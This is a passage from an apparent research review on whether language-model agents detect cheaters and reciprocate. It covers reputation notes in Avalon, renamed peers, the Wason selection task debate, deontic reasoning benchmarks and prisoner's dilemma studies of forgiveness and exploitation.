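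The descriptions were fairly stable. In their notes over the 50 games, the agents described Charlie as "subtle" 38 times, and the word they used most often for Alice was "straightforward". The descriptions were also associated with differences in behaviour. Ellawela counted the positive words about each player in the notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two players with the most, Alice and Diana, got onto approved teams 45.6 per cent more often than the two with the fewest, Bob and Eve. The gap was still 38 per cent after excluding the times players had picked themselves.

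Ellawela did not test whether the descriptions were accurate, and there is reason to doubt that they were. The software assigned roles at random before every game, so nobody could infer from a player's trustworthiness in the last game whether that player was good in this one. A player who happened to draw good roles early on would be praised without being any more reliable later. Bob seems to have noticed the problem in game 35, warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

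The notes could still have been useful if they captured how each player behaved in each role. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil. But they wrote this after learning his role, so they may have chosen the description to match it. A fair test would hide the roles and ask agents to guess them, with and without the notes. In a separate comparison, evil players won 40 of 60 games when agents had memories and 48 of 60 when they did not. Memory might have helped the good side, but a gap of this size could easily be chance.

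All five agents ran on the same model, so any lasting difference between them had to come from their notes, their luck with roles, or their names. Names alone can affect results. In 14,000 games of a simpler deception game, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) found that players called Bob won 56.0 per cent and those called Diana 53.8 per cent. This effect is much too small to explain the gap in Avalon, where Bob was among the less trusted players, but the Avalon names never changed, so the study can't separate the effect of a player's reputation from that of its name. Reassigning the names while letting each agent keep its notes about the others would have separated the two effects.

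### New names and group labels

Chen changed the names in the point-sharing games described earlier. Agents had handles from A1 to A8, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Even when Chen hid the group labels, agents gave more points to peers from their own group, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a lasting group bias. When Chen showed agents the same two peers under new handles but left the log unchanged, this favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points out of 10 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

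The models identified their peers by name, so they did not connect a renamed peer with its record. This doesn't show that they couldn't recognise a peer in other ways, because the renamed peers did nothing that could have identified them.

An agent can use a partner's group label in place of the missing name. When Chen left the labels visible, renaming the peers made almost no difference in 11 of the 15 models. After a history in which the groups had favoured their own members, most models also favoured complete strangers who carried their own group's label. This is a reasonable guess for an agent that has no record of a newcomer, but it rewards cheats from the agent's own group and penalises generous outsiders.

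Chen tested how models divide points when a partner's group membership conflicts with how that partner has treated them. In an invented history, each group favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's group had always been stingy to the agent, while one outsider had always been generous. With group labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave the generous outsider up to 8.9 points more than the stingy group member. The four smallest gave more to the stingy member, whose group they could still work out from the log. Showing the labels also moved some mid-sized models towards their own group. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring its own group member by 0.5.

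Most models also did not hold one member's misconduct against the rest of the group. After reading in the log that a group member had cheated, 14 of the 15 models gave that member almost nothing. Favouritism towards the uninvolved members changed by less than one point in 14 of the 15. So the stronger models can keep individual records apart and act on them, at least when each event is reliably labelled with a name and there are few agents.

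### Recognising a partner without its name

An agent's behaviour can reveal which model it runs on. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell which of 14 leading models was operating a web browser, using only its actions on the page. The best result was an F1 score of 96 per cent, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models can sometimes tell which family of models they are talking to, and are best at recognising their own. But thousands of agents may run on the same model, so knowing the family does not tell an agent which of them cheated it last week.

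There is better evidence that models can pick out individual people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents anonymous records to match with known individuals. In the hardest version of a task using Netflix film ratings, the agents identified 79.2 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In another task, they sometimes linked records to people without being asked. An agent with these skills might recognise an old partner behind a new name, but to reciprocate it would have to do so during a game and then act on it. Experimenters do not appear to have tested whether a model refuses to help a known defector under a new name, or whether a defector can escape its record by using a cooperator's name.

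Such tests would have to settle what makes an agent the same agent. A rat's body and memories stay together, but a developer can change an agent's name, instructions, memory or underlying model separately. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these, the memory and the persona (the written description of the character an agent plays). Fifty agents running on one Qwen model chatted freely on three simulated social platforms and wrote their own memories. The researchers added another agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and later exchanged memories between it and 20 of the others.

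A set of behavioural tests placed each agent on a scale from 0, the average of the ordinary agents, to 1, the most extreme result for the authoritarian one. Unaltered ordinary agents were on average 0.19 from 0, and the authoritarian agent was at 0.90. Ordinary agents given the authoritarian agent's memories moved to 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories was at 0.57. Memory and persona had similar effects, although the two are hard to separate because each agent had written its memories in character.

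In another test, the researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, then restarted the simulated world. Each account kept its persona. Leonard's regular contact had been an agent called Mary. In a comparison run without the swap, Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages in 24 hours. After the swap, Mary sent it none, even though it sent Mary 272. Mary instead sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn's account, which now held Leonard's memories.

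This is the nearest thing to a swapped-name experiment, and Mary's attention seems to have followed the memories rather than the account. But Mary may not have recognised Leonard. Jacquelynn's account sent many messages to Leonard's old contacts after the exchange, and Mary may simply have answered them. Thirty messages are also far fewer than 574, and the researchers ran this exchange only once. The agents also never gave up anything to help one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether favours would follow the memories as conversation did. If they did, an agent that recorded the favours it owed by account name would return them to the wrong partner.

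## Finding rule-breakers: the card selection task

An agent that knows who its partners are can still be exploited if it doesn't notice when one of them takes help and gives none back. Psychologists have studied how people detect such cheating mainly with a four-card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966.

*Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes the standard version of the task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The four cards show A, B, 2 and 5, and the rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other". Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

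The answer is A and 5. Only a card with an A and a number other than 2 breaks the rule. The A might have such a number on the back, and the 5 might have an A. The B can't break the rule, because the rule covers only cards with an A. The 2 can't either, because it fits the rule if there is an A on the back, and the rule doesn't apply if there is any other letter. More than 80 per cent of people get this wrong, usually by choosing A and 2, or A alone.

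In another version, the participant plays a police officer checking that everyone drinking beer in a bar is over 18. Each card stands for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, Coke, 24 and 16. The officer needs to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, since a Coke drinker can be any age and a 24-year-old can drink anything. Beer corresponds to the A and 16 to the 5, yet more than half of people solve this version.

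Researchers call the letter rule descriptive because it describes how things are, and the drinking rule deontic because it concerns what people must or may do.

### A specialised ability to detect cheaters

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that evolution has given people a specialised ability to detect cheaters, because reciprocity cannot last if cheaters go undetected. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (2015), they define a social contract as a rule of the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement". A cheater takes the benefit without meeting the requirement.

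They report that 65 to 80 per cent of people solve the card task when the rule is a social contract, compared with 5 to 30 per cent when it is descriptive. For example, 76 per cent solved it when the rule was that children who borrow their parents' car must fill up the tank, but only 26 per cent did when the rule was that a certain disease always makes people forgetful. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people do just as well with the unfamiliar rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face, provided the story presents cassava as a treat. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, chose the cards that could expose a cheater as often as Harvard students did.

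In some problems, looking for cheaters and looking for logical violations lead to different cards. Take the rule "If an employee has worked here for over ten years, that employee gets a pension". Logically, only a long-serving employee without a pension breaks it, so the cards to turn are "over ten years" and "no pension". But someone looking for employees with undeserved pensions would turn "pension" and "under ten years". When Cosmides tested rules switched in this way, about 70 per cent of people chose the cards that would expose a cheater, although these were logically wrong.

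More evidence comes from R.M., a man who injured his brain in a bicycle accident at 25. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (2002), Stone, Cosmides and colleagues tested him on 18 social contracts and 23 precautions (rules such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, you have to wear a safety mask"). He solved 38.9 per cent of the social contracts and 70 per cent of the precautions. People without brain damage solved about 70 per cent of each. Two other patients, whose injuries overlapped with R.M.'s, also did about equally well on both.

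R.M. probably did not do worse on the social contracts just because they were harder. The two sets of problems had the same logical form and almost the same average length, and the ones R.M. tended to get wrong were not those other people found hardest. His family also said he did not realise when people were taking advantage of him. But he is only one patient, and Stone and colleagues note that a patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen their case. R.M. also had trouble working out what other people think and feel, so his difficulty may have been with social situations in general rather than exchange in particular.

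### Permission, relevance and logic

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general schemas for permission and obligation from everyday experience of rules. The permission schema has four parts:

1. Anyone who takes the action must meet the precondition.
2. Anyone who does not take the action need not meet it.
3. Anyone who meets the precondition may take the action.
4. Anyone who does not meet it must not take the action.

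The first part picks out the beer drinker and the fourth picks out the 16-year-old. The same schema would explain why people do well on rules about both cassava root and toxic chemicals, without assuming any special ability to detect cheaters.

Cosmides and Tooby reply that people do badly with some permission rules. In one experiment, the rule required adolescents to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around an ankle before going out at night, and 80 per cent of participants solved the problem. When the rule required adolescents to do the same before taking out the garbage, only 44 per cent did. The permission schema predicts no difference, but someone looking for cheaters would do worse with the garbage rule, because nobody breaks it to gain a benefit.

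Intentions also affect how well people detect violations of social contracts. With one such rule, 68 per cent of participants were right when the story gave the possible rule-breaker a reason to cheat, but 27 per cent were right when it described her as well-meaning and inattentive. With precautions, it made no such difference whether the violation was accidental, presumably because a worker without a mask is in danger whether she forgot it or left it behind on purpose. These results are strong evidence against a single permission schema. However, 44 per cent is still above the usual range for descriptive rules, so people may find permission rules somewhat easier even when there is no benefit to gain by cheating.

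Sperber, Girotto and their colleagues doubt that the task measures reasoning at all. In their view, understanding the story is enough to make some cards seem relevant, and people choose those. An experimenter can therefore get people to answer correctly by making the rule-breaking case easy to imagine and important to know about. In Sperber and Girotto's example, a prince who has abolished unemployment benefits says that everyone of working age in his country has a job. Asked to check this, 70 per cent of participants correctly chose the 32-year-old and the person without a job. Only 25 per cent were right when the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job. Neither statement is a social contract, but an unemployed person of working age comes to mind more easily than a pensioner who works.

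The same approach can make a deontic rule hard to check. *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001) used a rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of participants chose the right cards. Only 15 per cent did so when they were told that the rule had lapsed and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway. Most people in this second group chose the card for a traveller to East Africa and the card for someone immunised, which is the usual mistake with descriptive rules.

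Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick replied in 2000 that a specialised mechanism should override a more general one, so cheater detection would take over whenever a story involved exchange. In *Use or misuse of the selection task?* (2002), Sperber and Girotto object that people have to understand a story before they can look for cheaters in it. They also point out that several experiments asked directly about cheating, which turns the puzzle into simple sorting. A cheater is someone who took the benefit and did not meet the requirement, just as a glider is something that flies and has no engine. They report that people easily sort things into such categories, even invented ones.

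This objection weakens the evidence from switched rules. Participants may have answered the question about cheating and ignored the one about the rule. They may also have taken the rule to imply its reverse, as people often do with promises. "If you wash the car, I'll give you ten pounds" suggests that you won't get the money if you don't wash the car. A participant who reads the pension rule that way makes no logical mistake by checking for undeserved pensions. But if finding cheaters is just sorting, finding people in danger should be too, and R.M. was much better at finding people in danger than at finding cheaters.

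Another objection is that the descriptive and deontic versions pose different logical problems. A card with an A and a 5 makes the letter rule false, whereas a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking law without making it false. Participants therefore have to decide whether the letter rule is true, but they take the drinking law for granted and check whether each person has obeyed it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that this difference explains the apparent evidence for cheater detection. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001) also attribute the main effects of deontic content to how people interpret the rule and to the demands of the task.

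The objection is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the contrast between the letter and beer tasks. But as Cosmides and Tooby point out, it does not explain the volcanic-rock experiment, because participants took both rules for granted. It also does not explain why so many people could check the prince's first claim, which was descriptive. The best evidence for a special sensitivity to cheating therefore comes from comparing one deontic rule with another. This evidence suggests that benefits and intentions matter, though researchers still disagree about whether a dedicated mechanism is responsible.

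### What language models do with the cards

Early studies of language models mostly compared realistic rules with arbitrary ones. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models did better with realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant in two of the five models. Their realistic rules included both social rules, such as needing a licence to drive, and non-social ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of obligations, let alone of exchanges.

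Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, separated social rules from other rules in a set of 350 problems. Their four main models, each with about 7 billion parameters, solved roughly 30 per cent of the realistic social problems. People typically solve 70 per cent, and guessing would solve about 17 per cent. The models did better with social rules than with other realistic rules, and familiarity with the rules made no detectable difference.

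Seals and Shalin also switched some social rules, so that a person who had met a requirement could receive a benefit. The models' scores fell considerably. People's scores fall too if researchers count only the logical answer as correct, because people choose the cards that expose cheaters. To tell whether a model did the same or was just confused, researchers need to look at which cards it chose, not only its score.

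Models have improved a great deal since then. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine open-weight models on 160 problems, half with descriptive rules and half with obligations or prohibitions. They started with 20 rules of each kind and made three more versions of each by adding "not" to the first part, the second part or both. A model had to choose both correct cards and no others. These are the percentages correct when the models saw no worked examples:

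| Model | Obligations and prohibitions | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| **Instruction-tuned models** | | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |

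Every model did better with obligations and prohibitions, and three of the four reasoning models were almost perfect. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, reached 91.2 per cent after seeing one worked example of each kind. Many of the remaining errors came from ignoring the word "not". One rule required a lawyer to file a document if a car was not in front of the building, and two models checked the card on which the car was in front of it.

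### Obligations are not always exchanges

Doing well on Abe and colleagues' rules does not necessarily mean that language models, like people, are especially good at finding cheaters. One of the rules, that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, is a precaution. The nurse gets no benefit in return for wearing gloves. R.M. did as well as other people on precautions, so a model with exactly his impairment could do well on this rule and still be bad at finding cheaters.

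The other deontic rules printed in the paper are not exchanges either. A guard must unlock a door when it is sunny, a visitor must enter a room when a lamp is on, and a lawyer must file a document depending on where a car is. Even if some of the unprinted rules were social contracts, the published scores would not show whether models did better on them, because they do not separate exchanges from other obligations.

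It is also uncertain whether obligation itself explains the higher scores. The descriptive rules paired things arbitrarily, such as multiples of three with musical instruments, while the deontic rules described people doing familiar things. Models may do better on rules about familiar activities, as Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest.

Abe and colleagues left out rules that only give permission, such as "If the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter", because strictly speaking nobody can break them. That was reasonable for a test of logic, but switched social contracts are often permissions of this kind, so the dataset lacks the rules that would best distinguish a search for cheaters from a search for logical violations.

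A better test would keep the rule the same and change the story. Suppose a club has the rule "If a member takes the boat out, that member must sweep the boathouse". In one story, taking the boat out is a treat, so the rule is a social contract. In another, it is an unpleasant chore. A third version replaces the sweeping with wearing a life jacket, which makes the rule a precaution. In each version, the model would be asked only which cards to turn over to see whether anyone had broken the rule, with no mention of cheating.

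A model that is good with obligations in general should do equally well in all three versions. A model with a special sensitivity to cheating should do better with the treat than with the chore. It should also do worse when a member forgets to sweep, but not when a member forgets a life jacket.

The strongest models could get everything right, so their scores alone may not reveal this. Switching the rule to "If a member sweeps the boathouse, that member may take the boat out" would avoid the problem. Strictly, no card can show a violation of this rule, but a model looking for cheaters would choose "took the boat out" and "did not sweep". Choosing those cards when the trip was a treat but not when it was a chore would be good evidence of sensitivity to cheating. A model that chose them in both stories would probably just be reading "may" as "may only".

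However, a model does not need a specialised ability to reciprocate. If it can check any clearly stated rule, it can check a social contract too, and the near-perfect scores suggest that some models could find a cheater when given the rule and the relevant facts. But in a repeated game, models usually have to identify defectors from the other players' moves, without a stated rule to check.

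## Telling cooperators from defectors in repeated play

In a repeated game, nobody gives the players a rule to check their partners against. They have only a list of moves, and to reciprocate well they may have to do four things with it:

1. notice that the partner has defected
2. work out what strategy the partner is following
3. withhold help from a partner who keeps defecting
4. resume helping if the partner reforms.

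Simple strategies leave some of these out. A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last move without judging what kind of partner it has, and a player using permanent retaliation never cooperates again after its partner defects.

Noticing a defection is usually easy for a language model in an experiment, because the prompt lists every move correctly. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested this by asking three models questions such as what a player had done in round 5. The models mostly answered between 80 and 100 per cent correctly, although Llama 2 had trouble adding up points until the researchers put the totals in the prompt. Noticing a defection is harder outside experiments, where a late delivery might be due to cheating, bad weather or a mistake in the buyer's own records.

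### What a list of moves can reveal

A long run of mutual cooperation says little about a partner's strategy. Someone who always cooperates would produce it, and so would someone playing tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation or win-stay, lose-shift. The differences appear only after a defection. Suppose a player defects once, in round 3, and cooperates in every other round. These are the partner's moves, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

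| Partner's strategy | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C |
| Permanent retaliation | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | D |

Permanent retaliation and win-stay, lose-shift still look the same in round 6, because a partner using win-stay, lose-shift is earning 5 points a round by defecting and has no reason to switch. If the player defects again in round 7, both earn only 1 point. The win-stay, lose-shift partner then returns to cooperation in round 8, while a permanent retaliator keeps defecting. A player's own moves therefore partly determine what the player can learn about a partner.

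In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the strategies of language models. They trained classifiers on the moves of four simple strategies, and the best classifier still named the right strategy about 94 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of moves were errors. But the models' games lasted only ten rounds, and a sequence that short can fit several strategies, so they also used fixed rules to list every strategy that matched. They found that win-stay, lose-shift was Llama 3.1 405B's most common strategy, with a share of 46.5 per cent, but this describes the model's moves and does not show that it was following that rule.

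### Accidents and forgiveness

Some defections are accidents. Game theorists call such accidents noise and simulate them by changing moves at random. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) ran tournaments in which each player's move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. At that rate, an accident affects about one round in five.

As the earlier example showed, one accident can start a feud between two tit-for-tat players. These are the moves and points when A means to cooperate in round 3 but defects by mistake:

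| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (accident) | C | D | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

From round 3 to round 8, each player gets 15 points instead of 18. Only another accident can break the pattern. If A cooperates by mistake in round 7, both return to cooperation, but if B defects by mistake in that round, both go on defecting. Over a very long game with occasional accidents, the pair spends equal time in each of the four possible outcomes and averages 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

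The usual remedy is to forgive some defections, but a player who forgives too many can be exploited. As calculated earlier, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points and then loses 3. If the other player forgives a share *q* of defections, the defector's expected loss falls to 3(1 − *q*). In a game that is almost certain to continue, defecting brings no net gain as long as *q* is no more than 1/3. Two players who each forgave a third of defections would end the feud above after two retaliations on average.

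### Early results on forgiveness

The first studies seemed to disagree about how forgiving language models are. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference.

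To check whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers then told it that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. This time GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. In this version of the game, defecting on a cooperator earned 10 points and mutual cooperation earned 8, and the partner was a program that never retaliated, so defecting was the highest-scoring choice. Akata and colleagues called GPT-4 unforgiving, but from round 2 onwards a player with a grudge would make the same moves as one exploiting a harmless partner. If the program had played tit-for-tat after its first defection, GPT-4 would have lost points by continuing to defect, and the two explanations would have been easier to tell apart.

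GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. The same hint makes people more forgiving. So GPT-4 could resume cooperating, but it needed a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

Fontana and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. To measure forgiveness, the researchers counted how often a model cooperated again after the opponent defected, then subtracted the times it kept defecting after the opponent had gone back to cooperating. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more cooperative than people typically are, and especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated.

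A random opponent cannot be won over or deterred, so a player scores the most points by defecting in every round. By that standard, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 forgave far too much. But they could not know at the start that the opponent was random, and a player can reasonably treat a rare defection by an apparently cooperative partner as an accident. The two studies used different models and different opponents, so they do not really contradict each other. All of these models are several generations old.

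### Extortionate and generous partners

*SODE* (May 2026) tests whether models treat good and bad partners differently. It covers five small open-weight models, three trained for reasoning and two instruction-tuned. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripted opponents, with standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximise total score.

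The opponents come from a 2014 experiment with people by Christian Hilbe and colleagues. Each opponent chooses at random, with odds that depend on what both players did in the previous round. These are its chances of cooperating, in per cent:

| Opponent | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
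| Strong extortion | 0 | 69.2 | 0 | 53.8 | 0 |
| Mild extortion | 0 | 85.7 | 0 | 78.6 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 100 | 15.4 |
| Strong generosity | 100 | 100 | 18.2 | 100 | 36.4 |

The extortioners start by defecting and never cooperate unless the model has just cooperated. Even then they sometimes defect, which gives them more than an equal share of the gains. The generous opponents always return cooperation and sometimes cooperate after a defection.

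*SODE* uses two measures of direct reciprocity. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with the generous opponents minus its rate with the extortioners. A model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time with generous opponents and 30 per cent with extortioners scores +0.60. The conditional cooperation drop is the cooperation rate after a round in which both players cooperated, minus the rate after a round in which the model cooperated and the opponent defected. A model that ignores its opponent scores about 0 on both.

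A tit-for-tat player makes a useful comparison. It would cooperate with the generous opponents in every round. With the extortioners it would soon fall into permanent mutual defection, after cooperating in about 11 per cent of rounds on average. Its scores would be about +0.89 and +1.00. These are the models' scores:

| Model | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | |
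| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B version | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| *Average* | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| **Instruction-tuned models** | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| *Average* | −0.03 | −0.07 |

*SODE* concludes that instruction-tuned models tend to comply passively and let partners exploit them. This fits Llama, which cooperated more after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation, but Gemma reacted in the right direction, though weakly. The difference between the instruction-tuned and reasoning averages also depends on only two of the reasoning models, because Olmo responded to its partners no more than Gemma did.

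Low discrimination can be a sound strategy, because refusing to help an extortioner loses points. Against the strong extortioner, a player who cooperates in all 30 rounds can expect about 55 points, while the extortioner collects about 113. A player who always defects gets only 30, since the extortioner then never cooperates. A player who cared only about its own points would therefore cooperate with all four opponents nearly all the time and have a discrimination score close to 0. People in Hilbe's experiment also cooperated less with extortioners, so a high discrimination score indicates human-like reciprocity more than skill at earning points.

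### A reminder about the long run

Qwen3-8B often justified defection by considering a single round. In round 14 of one game, it estimated that its partner cooperated about half the time, calculated that defecting would earn 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, and chose to defect. The calculation is correct for one round, but it assumes that the partner's behaviour does not depend on the model's moves.

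When the prompt included a one-sentence reminder that the move with the best immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total, Qwen3-8B's discrimination score rose from +0.53 to +0.80, not far below tit-for-tat's. Its cooperation drop hardly changed, from +0.93 to +0.91, because the model had already been quick to withhold help after a betrayal. The discrimination score improved mainly because the model kept cooperating with generous partners instead of drifting into defection.

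The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, whose score moved only from −0.12 to −0.10. The results show that Qwen3-8B could reciprocate better than it did by default, but *SODE* tried the reminder on only these two models, so the finding may not extend to other reasoning models. Even with the reminder, Qwen3-8B's cooperation with the extortioners collapsed, although steady cooperation would have earned it more, so it was not purely maximising its long-run points.

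### Mistaking tit-for-tat for constant defection

A player can score well on both measures just by copying its partner's last move, so neither shows that a model has worked out its partner's strategy. Chaipat Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured this inference more directly in a November 2026 study, in which the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 50 games against each of five opponents. As described earlier, they checked which move the model would choose after each sentence of its reasoning. They also gave it a multiple-choice question about the opponent's strategy and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

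The table compares the model's answers before and after reasoning. The best move is the one that would earn the model the most against that opponent from that point on.

| Opponent | Right strategy, before (%) | Right strategy, after (%) | Chance of best move, before (%) | Chance of best move, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 88 | 27 | 83 |
| Always defects | 91 | 96 | 34 | 94 |
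| Random | 0 | 26 | 32 | 87 |
| Permanent retaliation | 10 | 21 | 41 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 | 71 | 35 |

Reasoning helped a good deal with the two opponents that never change their move. With tit-for-tat, it barely improved identification and halved the chance that the model made the best move, which is to cooperate. The high figure for permanent retaliation overstates how well the model played, because defecting becomes the best move once the model has defected and triggered the retaliation. The model would have earned more by never triggering it.

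When the model defected against tit-for-tat, the opponent copied it. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this retaliation for the behaviour of a player that always defects. The model's estimated chance of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten.

In 94.6 per cent of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent's strategy, it had held the right belief earlier in its reasoning. In round 10 of one game, it was almost certain that it was facing tit-for-tat until it reread that it had defected in round 3. Within about eight sentences it had abandoned the idea, and its chance of defecting began to rise. The model also expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not its belief was correct.

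Some of these errors were unavoidable because the model saw only the last ten rounds. If both players had defected in all ten, tit-for-tat and constant defection would look identical. A longer window might have helped by including the early rounds in which the opponent cooperated. In *The Memory Curse*, by contrast, longer histories made many models cooperate less.

The model could also have tested its partner by cooperating for two rounds. A tit-for-tat player would return the first cooperative move in the second round, while a constant defector would not. The prompt's "good chance" of another round was 70 per cent, so a player who sticks to mutual defection can expect 3.3 more points. A player who returns to cooperation can expect 7 with a tit-for-tat partner. If the partner is a constant defector, the player loses an average of 1.7 points by making the two cooperative moves. The test is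 therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 32 per cent.

That calculation favours cooperation more clearly than the same calculation at the start of the game. With a 70 per cent chance of continuing, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat is worth 10 points from the first round, and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 9.8. A model that defected once early on therefore lost very little, but it lost much more if it didn't return to cooperation.

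### Detection without reciprocity

The same model was very good at recognising opponents that always cooperated, and it used this to exploit them. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Each defection earned it 5 points instead of 3 and left its partner with none. In another game, where the researchers could see the decision form, the model confidently identified the opponent as one that always cooperated and settled on defection as few as five sentences later.

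A player can recognize a cooperator and still exploit it. If the cooperator is unconditional, a player who wants only points will defect, because an unconditional cooperator never punishes defection. A model that does this is not reciprocating, because it withholds help when it is sure of receiving it.

The model could usually tell the two players apart, correctly identifying the unconditional cooperator 88 per cent of the time and the unconditional defector 96 per cent of the time. Its behaviour barely showed this. Judging by its answers after reasoning, it had about a 17 per cent chance of cooperating with the cooperator and a 6 per cent chance with the defector. *SODE* subtracts the second figure from the first, giving a score of about +0.10, which on its own would suggest that the model could not tell them apart.

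GPT-4's response to the partner that defected once may be another case of exploitation. GPT-4 cooperated even less when it was told in advance how that partner would behave, although it then had less to detect.

### Larger models

Affonso's April 2026 experiment covers larger models, although none as recent as the GPT-6 Astra that Chen tested. For each of 25 models, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated and how often after its partner had defected. The figures combine ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A perfect tit-for-tat player would score 100 and 0. These are some of the results, in per cent:

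| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, extended reasoning | 67.9 | 3.7 | 64.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.8 | 8.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 32.2 |
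| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |

After a defection, 20 of the 25 models cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time. The models differed much more in how often they returned cooperation, from 2.1 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 92.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano's low rate after a defection is not evidence that it detected the defection, because it almost never cooperated after cooperation either.

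GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, distinguished sharply between the two situations. Extended reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, distinguished between them less than its ordinary model, V3. These results do not support the idea that reasoning models reciprocate while instruction-tuned models comply passively. The pattern in *SODE* may be specific to the five small models it tested.

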